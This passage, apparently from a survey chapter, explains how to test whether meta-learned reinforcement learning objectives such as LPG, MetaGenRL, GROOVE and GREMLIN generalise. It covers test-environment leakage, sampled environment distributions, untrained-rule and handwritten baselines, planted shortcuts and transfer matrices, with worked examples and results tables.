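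One study compared a variant of RL² with a behaviour foundation model, giving each agent six episodes to adapt to a task. The foundation model trains without rewards, learns policies for many possible reward functions and then estimates from experience which reward function it faces. It adapted to new rewards when training used a single permutation, but its performance collapsed when training included several. The RL² variant improved with more permutations and more reward assignments, but it needed many of both before its scores on new tasks approached its training scores. A single average over new tasks would have hidden the difference between these weaknesses.

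Grigsby and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated walker with 10,000 randomly varied bodies, always rewarding them for walking forwards. In new bodies, the standard meta-learning agent was among the best of the methods they compared at walking forwards. But when they rewarded walking backwards or crouching instead, it failed to follow the new reward, which testing only on new bodies would not have revealed.

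Neither experiment tests a discovered objective, because the agents start the test with their trained weights. ColorGrid's permutation also changes only the observations. Movement and reward still follow the true grid, although Grigsby and colleagues treat the permutation as a change in dynamics. LPG never receives observations, so if its agent is tabular, relabelling the states makes no difference on average. For an objective like LPG, a test of dynamics should change something that affects its inputs, such as when rewards arrive or how random the environment is.

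### How test environments leak into the objective

A held-out environment stops being held out once its scores influence the objective, and this can happen without any training on it.

Tuning on the test environment can inflate an objective's score. Oh and colleagues note that people must choose settings such as the learning rate by hand when they use LPG in a new environment, as they do with handwritten algorithms. If a tester tries nine settings on the test environment and reports the best result, the score includes the benefit of that search. Choosing the best checkpoint by test score has a similar effect. Suppose a discovery run saves ten equally good versions of the objective, and each test score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 7.7 points too high.

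LPG's Atari result has a mild leak of both kinds. Oh and colleagues computed meta-gradients only on toy environments, but they chose the update rule and its settings by performance on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, and then reported scores on all 57 games, including those two. The other 55 games were not directly used in the choice, but a rule chosen on two Atari games may suit Atari better than one chosen on grid worlds. Excluding the two games from the count would partly fix the problem, and choosing the rule on a different suite would fix the rest.

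Reusing a benchmark is a slower kind of leak and is harder to notice. Researchers keep designs that did well on the benchmark and drop the others, so later designs can become fitted to it even if nobody tunes on a test score. Co-Reyes and colleagues started the search for their two best-known losses from DQN, which was developed on Atari. The losses may therefore be partly fitted to Atari, even though the search used only simpler tasks.

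Design choices can carry information in the same way. Oh and colleagues reset the memory of LPG's network at the end of each episode because this had improved generalisation in a preliminary experiment. They think the reset makes it harder for LPG to exploit patterns specific to an environment, which suggests that such overfitting is a real risk. But any environment that guided this choice is no longer strictly held out for the finished rule.

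The safest approach is to tune and select only on separate validation environments, freeze the objective and its settings, and then test it once on the held-out environments. DiscoGen, which tests algorithms written by language models, goes further by keeping its test sets hidden.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) proposes a more general remedy. Its concern is environment overfitting, where handwritten algorithms become specialised to the benchmarks people tune them on. The paper's extreme example is an "algorithm" that simply stores the best policy for Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It beats every algorithm that really learns. Simulators make environment overfitting easy because designers can generate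 unlimited data and may have little left to discover about the environment by the time of the test.

Whiteson and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the designer wants only the best score, though they stress that real bias is usually unintentional. This assumption fits a meta-learner better than a person, because a researcher can decide to ignore what they know about Mountain Car, while meta-gradient updates move the learned objective toward anything that raises return.

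Their remedy is to replace the single environment with what they call a generalised environment:

$$G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle$$

Here $\Theta$ is a set of environments and $\mu$ gives the probability of drawing each one. Designers can practise on as many draws as they like, and the evaluator then tests their algorithm on new draws. An algorithm that specialises in one environment will do poorly.

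Stating $G$ also makes clear how general an algorithm should be. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting an algorithm to the target distribution, which they consider always desirable, from overfitting it to the evaluation in a way that worsens performance on the target. If the target contained only three-step delays, rule B would be an excellent choice. It overfits only if the claim covers other delays.

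Publishing $G$ lets designers specialise in $G$ itself, which may be only a rough guess at the conditions that matter. In a secret version of the scheme, designers receive a fixed set of sample environments while a neutral third party keeps $G$ hidden. This protects better against such specialisation, but it suits competitions more than long-running research because someone has to keep the secret. Whiteson and colleagues also describe a version without secrecy, in which the evaluator draws a distribution at random and then draws environments from it, but this can require a prohibitive number of trials.

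To demonstrate the basic scheme, they tested a learning method that divides the range of each observed variable into tiles. The usual version needs to know the range in advance, while an adaptive version adjusts it during learning. Testing in a single environment gives the adaptive version no advantage, since the designer can look up the range. So they built random variants of Mountain Car and two other classic tasks, with different amounts of noise, different starting conditions and distorted observations. They tried 3,024 configurations of each method on 25 tuning environments and ran the best configuration on 100 new ones. On all three tasks, the adaptive method clearly beat a method with one fixed range wide enough for every environment, and did about as well as one given the correct range for each environment.

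They also warn against averaging scores across different environments, because reward scales are arbitrary, and suggest counting how often one algorithm beats another instead. When they pooled the three tasks, the configuration with the best average did significantly worse on this count than the one that won the most pairwise comparisons.

The same scheme works for a discovered objective. A tester could, for example, specify delays of 1 to 50 steps, episodes of 100 to 2,000 steps and reward scales of 0.1 to 100, then freeze the objective before drawing any test environments.

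### What independence is worth

Separate draws also provide stronger evidence than variations on one environment. Suppose that a general objective succeeds in 90% of environments and a fitted one in 30%, because the regularity it needs happens to be present in some of them. If the outcomes are independent, the probabilities of exactly five successes in six environments are

$$P(5 \mid \text{general}) = 6 \times 0.9^5 \times 0.1 \approx 0.354, \qquad P(5 \mid \text{fitted}) = 6 \times 0.3^5 \times 0.7 \approx 0.0102$$

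The result is about 35 times as likely under the general explanation.

Now suppose the six environments are near-copies, such as levels that differ only in wallpaper, so that an objective succeeds in all of them or in none. Six successes then count as one and favour the general explanation by only $0.9/0.3 = 3$ to 1, compared with $3^6 = 729$ to 1 in independent environments. A reader who initially gave the general explanation a 20% chance should raise this to about 90% after five successes in six independent environments, but only to about 43% after six successes in near-copies.

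Even a little doubt about whether the environments are independent weakens the evidence a lot. If there is a 10% chance that they are near-copies, six successes favour the general explanation by about 19 to 1 instead of 729 to 1, because a fitted objective is far more likely to pass what is effectively the same test six times than to pass six different tests.

Environments that look different can still be near-copies for this purpose, as games with the same delay are for rule B. The 30% chance that a fitted objective succeeds depends on how often the regularity occurs in the test environments. If a tester removes the regularity, so that a fitted objective succeeds only 5% of the time, one success favours the general explanation by 18 to 1, which is six times the ratio from all six near-copies together.

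### Changing the training set

A tester can also keep the held-out environments fixed, change the training environments and repeat the discovery. If transfer depends heavily on one kind of training environment, the objective probably reflects something important about that kind. If adding more varied training environments keeps improving performance in environments that look nothing like them, this is some evidence that the objective is becoming more general.

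Oh and colleagues ran such an experiment with three training sets. The full set had 15 environments, with five variants each of tabular grid worlds, random grid worlds and delayed chains. In the tabular grid worlds, the agent collects objects worth 1 or −1 at fixed locations. In the random grid worlds, the locations change each episode, so a table of states would be far too large and the agent needs a neural network. In the delayed chains, the length stays fixed while one agent trains but varies between agents, so a rule tied to a single delay, like rule B, would fail on most chains.

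LPG's transfer to Atari improved quickly as the training set grew. Agents trained with LPG exceeded human scores on 14 games. The delayed chains helped in particular, which makes sense because LPG has to rely on the agent's predictions for any reward beyond its 20-step window. LPG did worse on Atari overall than A2C, a handwritten algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together, but it beat A2C on a few Atari games and on most of the training environments. Oh and colleagues conclude that LPG specialises in certain kinds of problem, and they suggest that a small, carefully designed training set might be enough to discover a rule that works widely.

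The three sets differed in both the number and the kinds of environments they contained. Either difference could explain the improvement, so the experiment can't show whether a set's size or its design matters more.

### Separating number from informativeness

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* and ran experiments that separate the two factors. They kept LPG's design and changed only its training levels, using a program that generates grid worlds with different sizes, walls, objects and episode lengths. They then tested the resulting rules on four games from MinAtar, a simplified version of Atari.

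To isolate the effect of the number of levels, the researchers drew random training sets of different sizes, up to 1,024 levels. Because the sets were random, the levels in larger sets were no more informative on average. Performance rose significantly with set size, both overall and on three of the four games. DiscoRL's developers later reported a similar improvement from using more games for discovery.

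To isolate informativeness, Jackson and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of levels. Five tabular grid worlds that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand worked better than five random levels. They also worked better overall than 64 random levels and, on the game Asterix, better than 1,024. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to the handcrafted levels' emphasis on randomness and credit assignment (working out which actions earned a reward). That is plausible, but they tested only one handcrafted set, so the comparison can't show which of its features helped.

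They also looked for a way to find informative levels automatically. Their method, GROOVE, uses regret, but the regret of a learning rule and not, as in the work on goal misgeneralisation, of a policy. In the notation used so far,

$$\text{Regret}(\alpha, e) = V_e(\alpha^*_e) - V_e(\alpha)$$

where $V_e(\alpha)$ is the expected return in level $e$ of an agent that has finished training with objective $\alpha$, and $\alpha^*_e$ is the best possible objective for that level. Nobody knows $\alpha^*_e$, so GROOVE uses A2C in its place:

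$$\text{Regret}^{\text{A2C}}(\alpha, e) = V_e(\text{A2C}) - V_e(\alpha)$$

GROOVE trains one agent on the level with A2C and another with the learned rule, then compares their final returns. If A2C reaches 0.8 and the learned rule reaches 0.5, the regret is 0.3, so the level is probably useful for training the rule. On an impossible level, both agents get zero return, so the regret is zero.

Before using regret in GROOVE, the researchers tested it on fixed training sets. They trained LPG, ranked 10,000 unseen levels by regret and trained a new LPG on the top-ranked ones. At every set size, the top-ranked levels gave better overall transfer than the same number of random levels. The gap narrowed as the sets grew, since larger sets have to include lower-regret levels.

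GROOVE repeats this selection throughout discovery. It stores up to 4,000 levels, favouring those with high regret, and each new agent is equally likely to get a stored level or a new one.

In a grid world, one can also compute regret against the optimal policy exactly, but selecting levels by this value gave worse results on all four Min-Atar games. Jackson and colleagues suspect that it favours artificially difficult levels because it ignores how long a policy takes to learn. A2C also worked better as the comparison than PPO. They point out that LPG can represent A2C's updates but not PPO's, so LPG should be able to learn from any level that A2C can solve. A2C therefore partly determines which levels count as informative. A level that requires something A2C cannot do gets a low regret, even if a general rule ought to handle it.

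After discovery on grid worlds alone, GROOVE had a higher mean score than LPG on 39 Atari games, a lower one on 17, and the same score on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers had tuned the shared settings for LPG, so tuning is unlikely to explain GROOVE's advantage. If the 56 untied games were independent, two equally good rules would produce a split this uneven about once in 200 comparisons, but the games all come from one suite, so the evidence is weaker than that. Both rules performed well below the best handwritten algorithms.

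GROOVE's advantage over LPG was clearer on environments closer to the training levels. On new grid worlds from the same generator, LPG failed to reach 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE did. On four games from Procgen, a suite with program-generated levels, GROOVE did better on two, LPG did better on one, and there was no difference on the fourth. Jackson and colleagues chose these four because A2C could learn them, while it could not learn most Procgen games. This is a sensible way to avoid games where neither rule learns anything, but it limits the result to games that suit A2C, which GROOVE had also used to choose its training levels.

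## Adding baselines and controls

New agents trained with a frozen objective can score highly in a well-chosen held-out environment even if the objective contributed little. Most of the score may come from the agents' network, stored experience and handwritten value estimates, or the environment may be so easy that almost any algorithm would succeed. A control tests one of these explanations by repeating the experiment with one thing changed.

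### The untrained rule

The easiest control is to train agents with the objective's initial, random parameters and change nothing else. This tests whether the rest of the system learns regardless of the objective. If agents do as well with the untrained objective as with the trained one, discovery has added nothing, however high the score. Measuring a policy that acts at random and never learns also helps, because any advantage the untrained objective has over random play comes from the rest of the system.

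The untrained rule is usually easy to beat. Rule B, which credits each press only with the reward three steps later, would beat it in any environment with a three-step delay. Failing to beat the untrained rule is therefore a serious problem for an objective, but an objective that does beat it may still be fitted to its environments.

How much a pass means also depends on where discovery started. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) compares ways of discovering several kinds of rule, including LPO, a learned replacement for the part of PPO that discourages large policy changes. As in the original LPO work, the search started close to PPO's formula. An untrained LPO is therefore roughly PPO, and a trained version that beats it has improved on a good handwritten algorithm. If a rule starts from random weights, beating its untrained version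 may only mean that it has begun to work.

### The same system without the learned part

Another control removes the learned part of the system and keeps the handwritten parts. If the score stays the same, the handwritten parts produce it.

This is simplest for a learned reward, because the agent still has the task's own reward to learn from. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for internal rewards in MiniGrid, a suite of small grid puzzles with keys and doors. The rewards depended on seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and operating a door or box. PPO trained agents on the sum of this reward and the task's own. On a held-out puzzle, agents with the selected reward had a mean success rate of 0.457 over all of training, compared with 0.004 for PPO alone and 0.064 for PPO with a handwritten novelty bonus. The searched reward clearly helped,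 but a hand-designed reward tailored to the key and locked door in that puzzle reached 0.768.

Removing a learned loss or update rule would leave the agent unable to learn, so the tester has to replace it with a plain handwritten one. For MetaGenRL, DDPG comes close to this control. DDPG earned a higher return than MetaGenRL on the one-legged hopper, which is evidence against discovery in that environment.

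Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, made a cleaner substitution in tasks where agents cooperate by running the same PPO system with either Adam, a standard handwritten optimiser, or OPEN, a learned one. They measured how much better an agent finished when its teammate learned from their shared experience instead of from a separate simulation. The difference was −0.04 with Adam and between 0.17 and 0.24 with OPEN. Since the networks, stored data and loss were identical, the optimiser is the likely explanation. With Disco103, the update rule that DiscoRL's developers released, the difference was 0.70. However, that system also had a different critic, network width and store of experience, so it's harder to say how much came from the learned rule.

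A tester can also remove only some of the learned part's inputs. Goldie and colleagues included a "No Features" optimiser that receives parameters, gradients and momentum, but not OPEN's extra information, such as how far training has progressed and which neurons have gone inactive. If it performed as well as OPEN, the extra inputs would have contributed nothing.

### A handwritten algorithm with equal tuning and data

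Comparing the discovered objective with a good handwritten algorithm shows whether it is worth using. A fair comparison gives both the same number of tuning trials on the same validation environments, and the same amount of experience. Otherwise, one may do better only because it had more tuning or more experience.

Work on learned optimisers for ordinary supervised learning shows that a narrow comparison can hide weaknesses. *VeLO* (2022) reported that its learned optimiser was on average more than seven times faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, though not better than extensive tuning with thousands of trials. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) retested it on a set of workloads that were less like its training tasks and on which the original comparison had used only Adam. VeLO was not faster than a range of off-the-shelf optimisers with default settings, and it did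 not do better at minimising both training and validation loss. It was also sensitive to the number of training steps the user has to specify, although its developers had presented it as free of such settings.

Luo and Li compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. They varied the learning rate and the strength of the bonus for random exploration across 432 runs to check that their findings did not depend on one choice of settings.

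A difference in how much past data two algorithms store can reverse which one scores higher. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained agents on Catch and reversed the effect of their actions halfway through. After the reversal, Disco103's area under the learning curve was 0.516 higher than that of DQN, a handwritten algorithm that learns the value of each action from stored experience. But DQN's store held 100,000 past steps, many from before the reversal. When Luo reduced the store to 28,672 steps to match Disco103's, DQN led by 0.090. When Luo instead emptied DQN's store at the moment of the reversal, DQN led by 0.315. Disco103 had seemed better at adapting mainly because DQN was still learning from out-of-date experience.

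The search for an objective needs a baseline too. Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that uses earlier results to choose new candidates. Each search tried 120 candidate rewards, with three agents per candidate on each of two training puzzles. The three best CMA-ES candidates all scored higher than the three best random ones, but the order reversed when these candidates were retested with ten new agents per puzzle. The reward selected from CMA-ES did better on the held-out puzzle than the one from random search, but the two did not differ reliably on the training puzzles. A sophisticated search may therefore add little, though Metoyer selected only one reward from each search, so the comparison does not show which method is better in general.

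Anyone who claims that discovery is a better use of computation than tuning has to count the computation used for discovery, which for VeLO was about 4,000 TPU-months of training. Someone choosing between two finished algorithms can ignore it.

If a handwritten algorithm beats the discovered objective under equal conditions, there is no practical reason to use the objective in that environment. The loss doesn't show that the objective is fitted, though. LPG did worse than A2C on Atari overall, but it still trained agents well on many games unrelated to its training environments. Changes in the gap between the objective and the handwritten algorithm make fitting easier to recognise. If the gap widens sharply when the tester removes one regularity from the environment, the objective probably relied on that regularity.

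### Pretraining on the same environments

A handwritten algorithm that starts from scratch doesn't use the training environments. A tougher baseline is multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning, which trains one policy on all the training environments, then continues training it in the new one.

Zhao, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared it with three meta-learning methods: RL², Reptile, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly, and PEARL, which infers the task from recent experience without changing its weights. Pretraining did as well as these methods or better on three benchmarks:

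- On CoinRun, from the Procgen suite, they pretrained on up to 10,000 levels and tested on 20 new ones. Fine-tuning adapted best, while RL² did not improve during the test at all.
- On RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, they trained on ten tasks and tested on an eleventh, with five different choices of the held-out task. Without demonstrations of the new task, fine-tuning matched Reptile and clearly beat both PEARL and training from scratch.
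- On Atari, they trained on up to ten games and gave each agent 100,000 steps on each of five new games. Training from scratch was competitive with everything else, so here the methods tied largely because none of them transferred well.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that meta-learning looked better in earlier work because the test tasks were only variations of the training tasks, such as the same robot running backwards. They also caution that ten games may be too few to show how well pretraining can work.

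Later work has developed both approaches. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pretrained agents across several suites, including Atari and simulated control tasks, and fine-tuned them on held-out environments. Grigsby and colleagues combined training with and without labelled rewards. Their hybrid, MetaBFM, can match ordinary meta-learning on familiar kinds of task and also follow some reward functions from outside the training set.

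None of these comparisons included a frozen objective that trains fresh agents. If pretraining beat one, the training environments would be more useful as a source of skills than of learning rules. But that would not show that the objective is fitted, because the pretrained policy starts with trained weights and the fresh agent starts untrained. The pretraining baseline also needs compatible inputs and actions. Zhao and colleagues had to pad every Atari game to 18 actions, whereas an objective like LPG works with any number of actions.

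### Scrambled environments

A discovery run might improve an objective without learning anything from how rewards follow actions. To check this, a tester can repeat the discovery on environments that match the originals in everything but their useful structure, then compare how well the two resulting objectives transfer.

A complete scramble gives each episode the rewards from a different one. The sizes and timing of the rewards stay realistic, but no action affects them, so every policy has the same expected return and the meta-gradient averages out to zero. Agents trained with the resulting rule should do no better than agents trained with the untrained rule. If they do better, the improvement must have come from something else. For instance, the researchers may have picked the best of many saved versions by its score in real environments.

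Scrambling only part of an environment leaves it learnable. In LPG's delayed chains, for example, the first action determines a reward at the end of the episode. A matched set of chains could give the same reward immediately and keep the length and noise unchanged. The outer loop could still find, say, an update size that suits the agents' network. If the objective discovered on these chains handled long delays as well as the original, practice with delays would not explain LPG's success.

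Experience with language models suggests that training on scrambled rewards can change performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Shao and colleagues found some models became much better at mathematics when trained with random or incorrect rewards, and that Wu and colleagues attributed such gains to test answers the models had memorised earlier. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that other researchers found no consistent improvement and sometimes a decline. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that early checkpoints of one model barely improved under either correct or random rewards, while some random-reward runs started from the middle of its training reached high accuracy. This suggests that random rewards bring out abilities the model already has. A learning rule with random weights has no such abilities, but a rule that starts near PPO does,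 so its scrambled version should be compared with its own starting point.

### The planted shortcut

All of these controls rely on the test being able to detect a fitted objective. To check that it can, the tester plants a shortcut in the training environments, such as a fixed reward delay of three steps, and runs the discovery process there. The discovered objective's score should then fall when the tester changes the delay to eight steps.

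Some of the fall may only mean that longer delays are harder. To allow for this, the tester also discovers an objective on environments that are identical except that the delay varies. If $S_p(d)$ is the score of agents trained with the planted objective at delay $d$, and $S_v(d)$ is the score with the varied one, the part of the fall due to the shortcut is

$$D = \big[S_p(3) - S_p(8)\big] - \big[S_v(3) - S_v(8)\big]$$

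If the planted objective falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the varied one from 1.0 to 0.9, then $D = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$.

If a planted objective's score does not fall, the meta-learner may have found a general rule despite the shortcut, or the test may be too weak to expose the shortcut. Running the hand-written rule B through the same test shows which explanation is right, because rule B certainly depends on the delay. If rule B's score doesn't fall either, the test is too weak. If only rule B's score falls, the test works and the meta-learner did not learn the shortcut.

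A successful check shows only that the test can detect the kind of regularity the tester planted. For example, a test that detects a fixed delay may still miss a fixed episode length.

Metoyer ran a related experiment in the opposite direction, by adding an exploit that was absent during discovery. In Metoyer's reward, each kind of event relieves a "need" that starts at $h_0 = 0.5$ in every episode. The agent's drive is the weighted sum of the squared needs, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls. Metoyer then gave agents a free action that sets every need to zero. Pressing it at the start of an episode pays

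$$P_0 = \sum_k w_k h_0^2 = 0.25 \times (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) \approx 0.64$$

which is the most this reward can pay in a whole episode. Because $P_0$ was positive, Metoyer publicly registered the prediction that learning would collapse before running the test. Mean success on one of the training puzzles fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which is below the 0.286 that PPO reached with no internal reward. In the comparison condition, the action existed but did nothing, so an extra button alone can't explain the fall. By the end, agents pressed it on only 7.9% of steps, less often than a random policy would, so the drop in success is better evidence of harm than the pressing itself.

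This failure is convincing, but it isn't evidence that the search fitted the reward to its training puzzles, because a handwritten reward of a similar form failed in the same way in Metoyer's earlier study. The weakness came from the form of the reward, and the search could not select against it because no training puzzle contained the exploit.

### A protocol and its expected results

For a claim that an objective handles delayed reward, the controls fit together as follows:

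1. Prepare three training sets that match in everything except how reward arrives. The delay varies in one, is always three steps in another, and in the last each episode gets another episode's rewards.
2. Run the meta-learner several times on each set.
3. Tune every rule and every handwritten algorithm on separate validation environments, with the same number of trials, the same training steps and the same capacity for stored experience. Then freeze all the settings.
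4. Train fresh agents in held-out environments, once with a delay of three and once with a delay of eight.
5. Look at rule B and the planted objective first. If rule B's score does not fall, repair the test before looking at the candidate's results.

In the earlier example with 12 presses, where agents that press at random earn half the available reward, the scores should look roughly like this:

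| Rule that trains the agents | Delay of 3 | Delay of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate, if general | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Candidate, if fitted to the delay | Near 1 | About 0.5 |
| Rule B, written by hand | 1 | 0.5 |
| Objective discovered with the planted delay | Near 1 | About 0.5 |
| Objective discovered with scrambled rewards | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Untrained rule | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Handwritten algorithm | Near 1 | Near 1 |

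Real results will rarely be this clear. If the candidate falls to 0.8 at the longer delay and the handwritten algorithm stays near 1, the candidate probably depends partly on the delay. If both fall to 0.8, the environment has probably just become harder. If both stay near 1, the final scores don't distinguish them, so the tester should compare how quickly agents reached those scores. An objective that only matches a simple handwritten rule in the same system may be general, but discovering it has not improved on what people could already write.

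### GREMLIN

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used several of these controls to ask whether random neural networks could replace human-designed games as training environments. In each generated game, the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions and an episode lasts exactly 128 steps. One random network determines how actions change the state. Two more determine the reward:

$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2} f(s_{t+1})$$

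The anchor $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is a fixed random strategy, and the agent loses half a point whenever it acts differently. The function $f$ gives the next state a random score between −1 and 1.

Many random games would be pointless to learn, so Gaspard screened them. A game passed if two agents trained with Double DQN each beat both the best constant action and the best repeating pattern of actions. From the first 48 games that passed, Gaspard chose 16: eight where Double DQN had the largest advantage, four where it also beat the anchor, and four at random. Gaspard then followed DiscoRL's procedure in a single discovery run on these games, starting from random weights. The run used 224.8 million steps, while an earlier DiscoRL rule needed about 34.2 billion, roughly 150 times as many, to reach its best version.

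Gaspard then froze the rule and trained fresh agents for 4 million steps each. They did better with the trained rule than with the untrained one on all 16 training games, all four held-out games from the same generator and all six human-designed tasks. The untrained rule was about as good as random play on the generated games, so this shows that discovery produced a working rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is good.

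The rule lost to DQN on every training game, although it closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN, depending on how Gaspard had chosen the games. It beat DQN on one of the four held-out games and closed 96% of the gap on average across the four. These games came from the same generator and passed the same screening as the training games, so they are close to new levels of a familiar game.

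The human-designed tasks were a much harder test. The table gives the mean final return of five agents, with the standard deviation between agents:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 ± 1 | −227 ± 153 | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
| Lunar lander | −185 ± 11 | 47 ± 23 | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 3.5 ± 2.8 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
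| Space Invaders | 150 ± 6 | 178 ± 139 | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Qbert | 161 ± 10 | 282 ± 133 | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 75 ± 3 | 189 ± 26 | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

GREMLIN scored below DQN on all six tasks and below Disco103 on five. Its gains over the untrained rule were uneven. On the lunar lander and Seaquest, each of its five agents outscored all five agents trained with the untrained rule, which would have a 1 in 252 chance of happening on a given task if the two rules performed equally well. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, but the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule.

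Disco103 itself scored lower than DQN on four of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. These results are limited evidence of how well Disco103 can perform, because DiscoRL's developers trained large networks on images for 200 million steps per game, whereas Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the Atari console's 128 bytes of memory. But the small agents can't be the only reason for GREMLIN's weak scores, because Disco103 trained the same agents to higher returns on most tasks.

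GREMLIN did relatively better on its 16 training games, beating Disco103 on nine of them, though with only two agents per game. Either a rule fitted to the generated games or a general rule that had not finished training would show this pattern.

The comparison with DQN was fairly even on data. The learned rules could store 28,672 steps (1,024 stretches of 28), and DQN could store 32,768. The comparison was less even at test time, when DQN chose its best action while agents trained with the learned rules kept sampling theirs. The screening also favoured DQN on the generated games, since Gaspard kept only games that a close relative of DQN could learn. The screening can't explain DQN's lead on the human-designed tasks, which nobody screened this way.

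There was only one discovery run, so nobody knows whether another would find an equally good rule. The five agents per task show only how reliably this particular rule trains agents.

The generated games also contain regularities that Gaspard did not vary. Every episode lasts 128 steps, and the anchor rewards or punishes each action immediately. A rule that mostly credits immediate reward could do well on many of these games. In Acrobot, however, the agent is penalized on every step until it reaches the goal, and it has to build up momentum to get there. After 500,000 steps, almost no attempts by GREMLIN's agents had succeeded, but by 4 million steps four of the five agents had learned to reach the goal. So the rule can handle delayed success, though slowly. Delaying the anchor's reward by several steps in some of the generated games would measure the effect of delay without also changing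 the observations and the number of actions, as Acrobot does.

Gaspard did not discover a rule on scrambled games but proposes, as a similar control, spending the same computation on unscreened neural games and on simple procedural tasks to see whether the resulting rules are any worse. If they were just as good, the anchor and the screening would have contributed little, and almost any easily generated collection of learnable games might have worked.

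## Measuring transfer and its uncertainty

Tests with controls produce scores for many combinations of objectives, agents and environments. A transfer matrix organises these scores, with a row for each set of training environments and a column for each test environment. The entry $S_{ij}$ is the mean score that fresh agents get in environment $j$ after training with objectives discovered on training set $i$.

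### The gap and the advantage

Kirsch and colleagues reported enough scores to fill in a matrix for MetaGenRL. The table gives mean returns, with scores in held-out environments in bold. It also includes RL², EPG (an older system that evolves its loss) and four handwritten algorithms. Off-policy REINFORCE learns from stored experience, while the on-policy version learns only from the current policy's latest experience.

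| Method | Training environments | Running robot | Hopper | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | Robot, hopper | 2,185 | 2,433 | **18** |
| MetaGenRL | Robot, lander | 2,551 | **2,363** | 258 |
| MetaGenRL | Hopper, lander | **4,160** | 2,966 | 146 |
| MetaGenRL | Hopper | **3,646** | 2,937 | **−62** |
| MetaGenRL | Lander | **4,366** | **2,717** | 244 |
| RL² | Robot, hopper | 5,180 | 289 | **−479** |
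| RL² | Robot, lander | 2,218 | **5** | 283 |
| EPG | Robot, hopper | −571 | 20 | **−540** |
| EPG | Robot, lander | −701 | **8** | −707 |
| PPO | None | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |
| DDPG | None | 8,315 | 2,718 | 288 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | None | −88 | 1,804 | 168 |
| On-policy REINFORCE | None | 38 | 565 | 120 |

The gap between training and held-out scores is meant to show how much an objective depends on having seen an environment before. Subtracting across a row doesn't work well, because a return of 250 is excellent on the lander and terrible on the running robot. It is better to stay within a column and compare the objectives that had that environment in their training set with those that did not:

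$$\text{Gap}_j = \bar{S}_j^{\,\text{seen}} - \bar{S}_j^{\,\text{unseen}}$$

A small gap can accompany a useless objective. EPG's losses trained agents to a return of 20 on the hopper when the hopper was in the training set and 8 when it was not. The gap is only 12 points, but PPO reached 1,894. An untrained rule would have no gap at all, since its agents learn nothing anywhere. So the gap needs a companion, the advantage over a baseline with score $B_j$ in the held-out environment:

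$$A_{ij} = S_{ij} - B_j$$

EPG's advantage over PPO on the unseen hopper is $8 - 1{,}894 = -1{,}886$.

For MetaGenRL, the gap on the hopper is 239, or about 9% of the average score of the objectives trained on it. On the lander, the average falls from 216 for objectives trained on it to −22 for the others. On the running robot, the gap is negative, with agents averaging 4,057 under objectives that were not trained on it and 2,368 under those that were. This is hard to explain if the objectives simply fit their training environments. However, the rows also differ in their other training environments, and each rests on only six discovery runs, so chance may account for some of the gap.

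### What each comparison supports

MetaGenRL outperforms PPO in five of its seven held-out entries, all but the two on the lander. It outperforms DDPG in none of them, although the loss discovered on the lander alone scores within a point of DDPG on the hopper. Whether MetaGenRL "transfers" therefore depends a lot on which handwritten algorithm it is compared with.

On the unseen hopper, the losses discovered on the robot and the lander did better than PPO, but PPO differs from MetaGenRL in more than its objective, since it does not reuse old experience. Off-policy REINFORCE, which scored 1,804 against MetaGenRL's 2,363, is a cleaner comparison. Kirsch and colleagues ran it in the same implementation and replaced only the learned loss with a handwritten one, so the critic and stored experience can't explain the difference of 559. It is a fairly weak baseline, though, because its formula is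 biased when the experience comes from older policies. The comparison supports the claim that discovery found a better loss than this formula for this system, in an environment not used for discovery.

MetaGenRL's losses did not beat PPO on all three tasks, since they scored 18 on the unseen lander and PPO scored 187. Including the lander in the training set raised the score to 258 in one case, which looks like fitting. But training on the lander did not guarantee a high score. Of the two four-environment training sets that included it, one produced losses that scored 201 on the lander, and the other produced the losses mentioned earlier, which scored −71.

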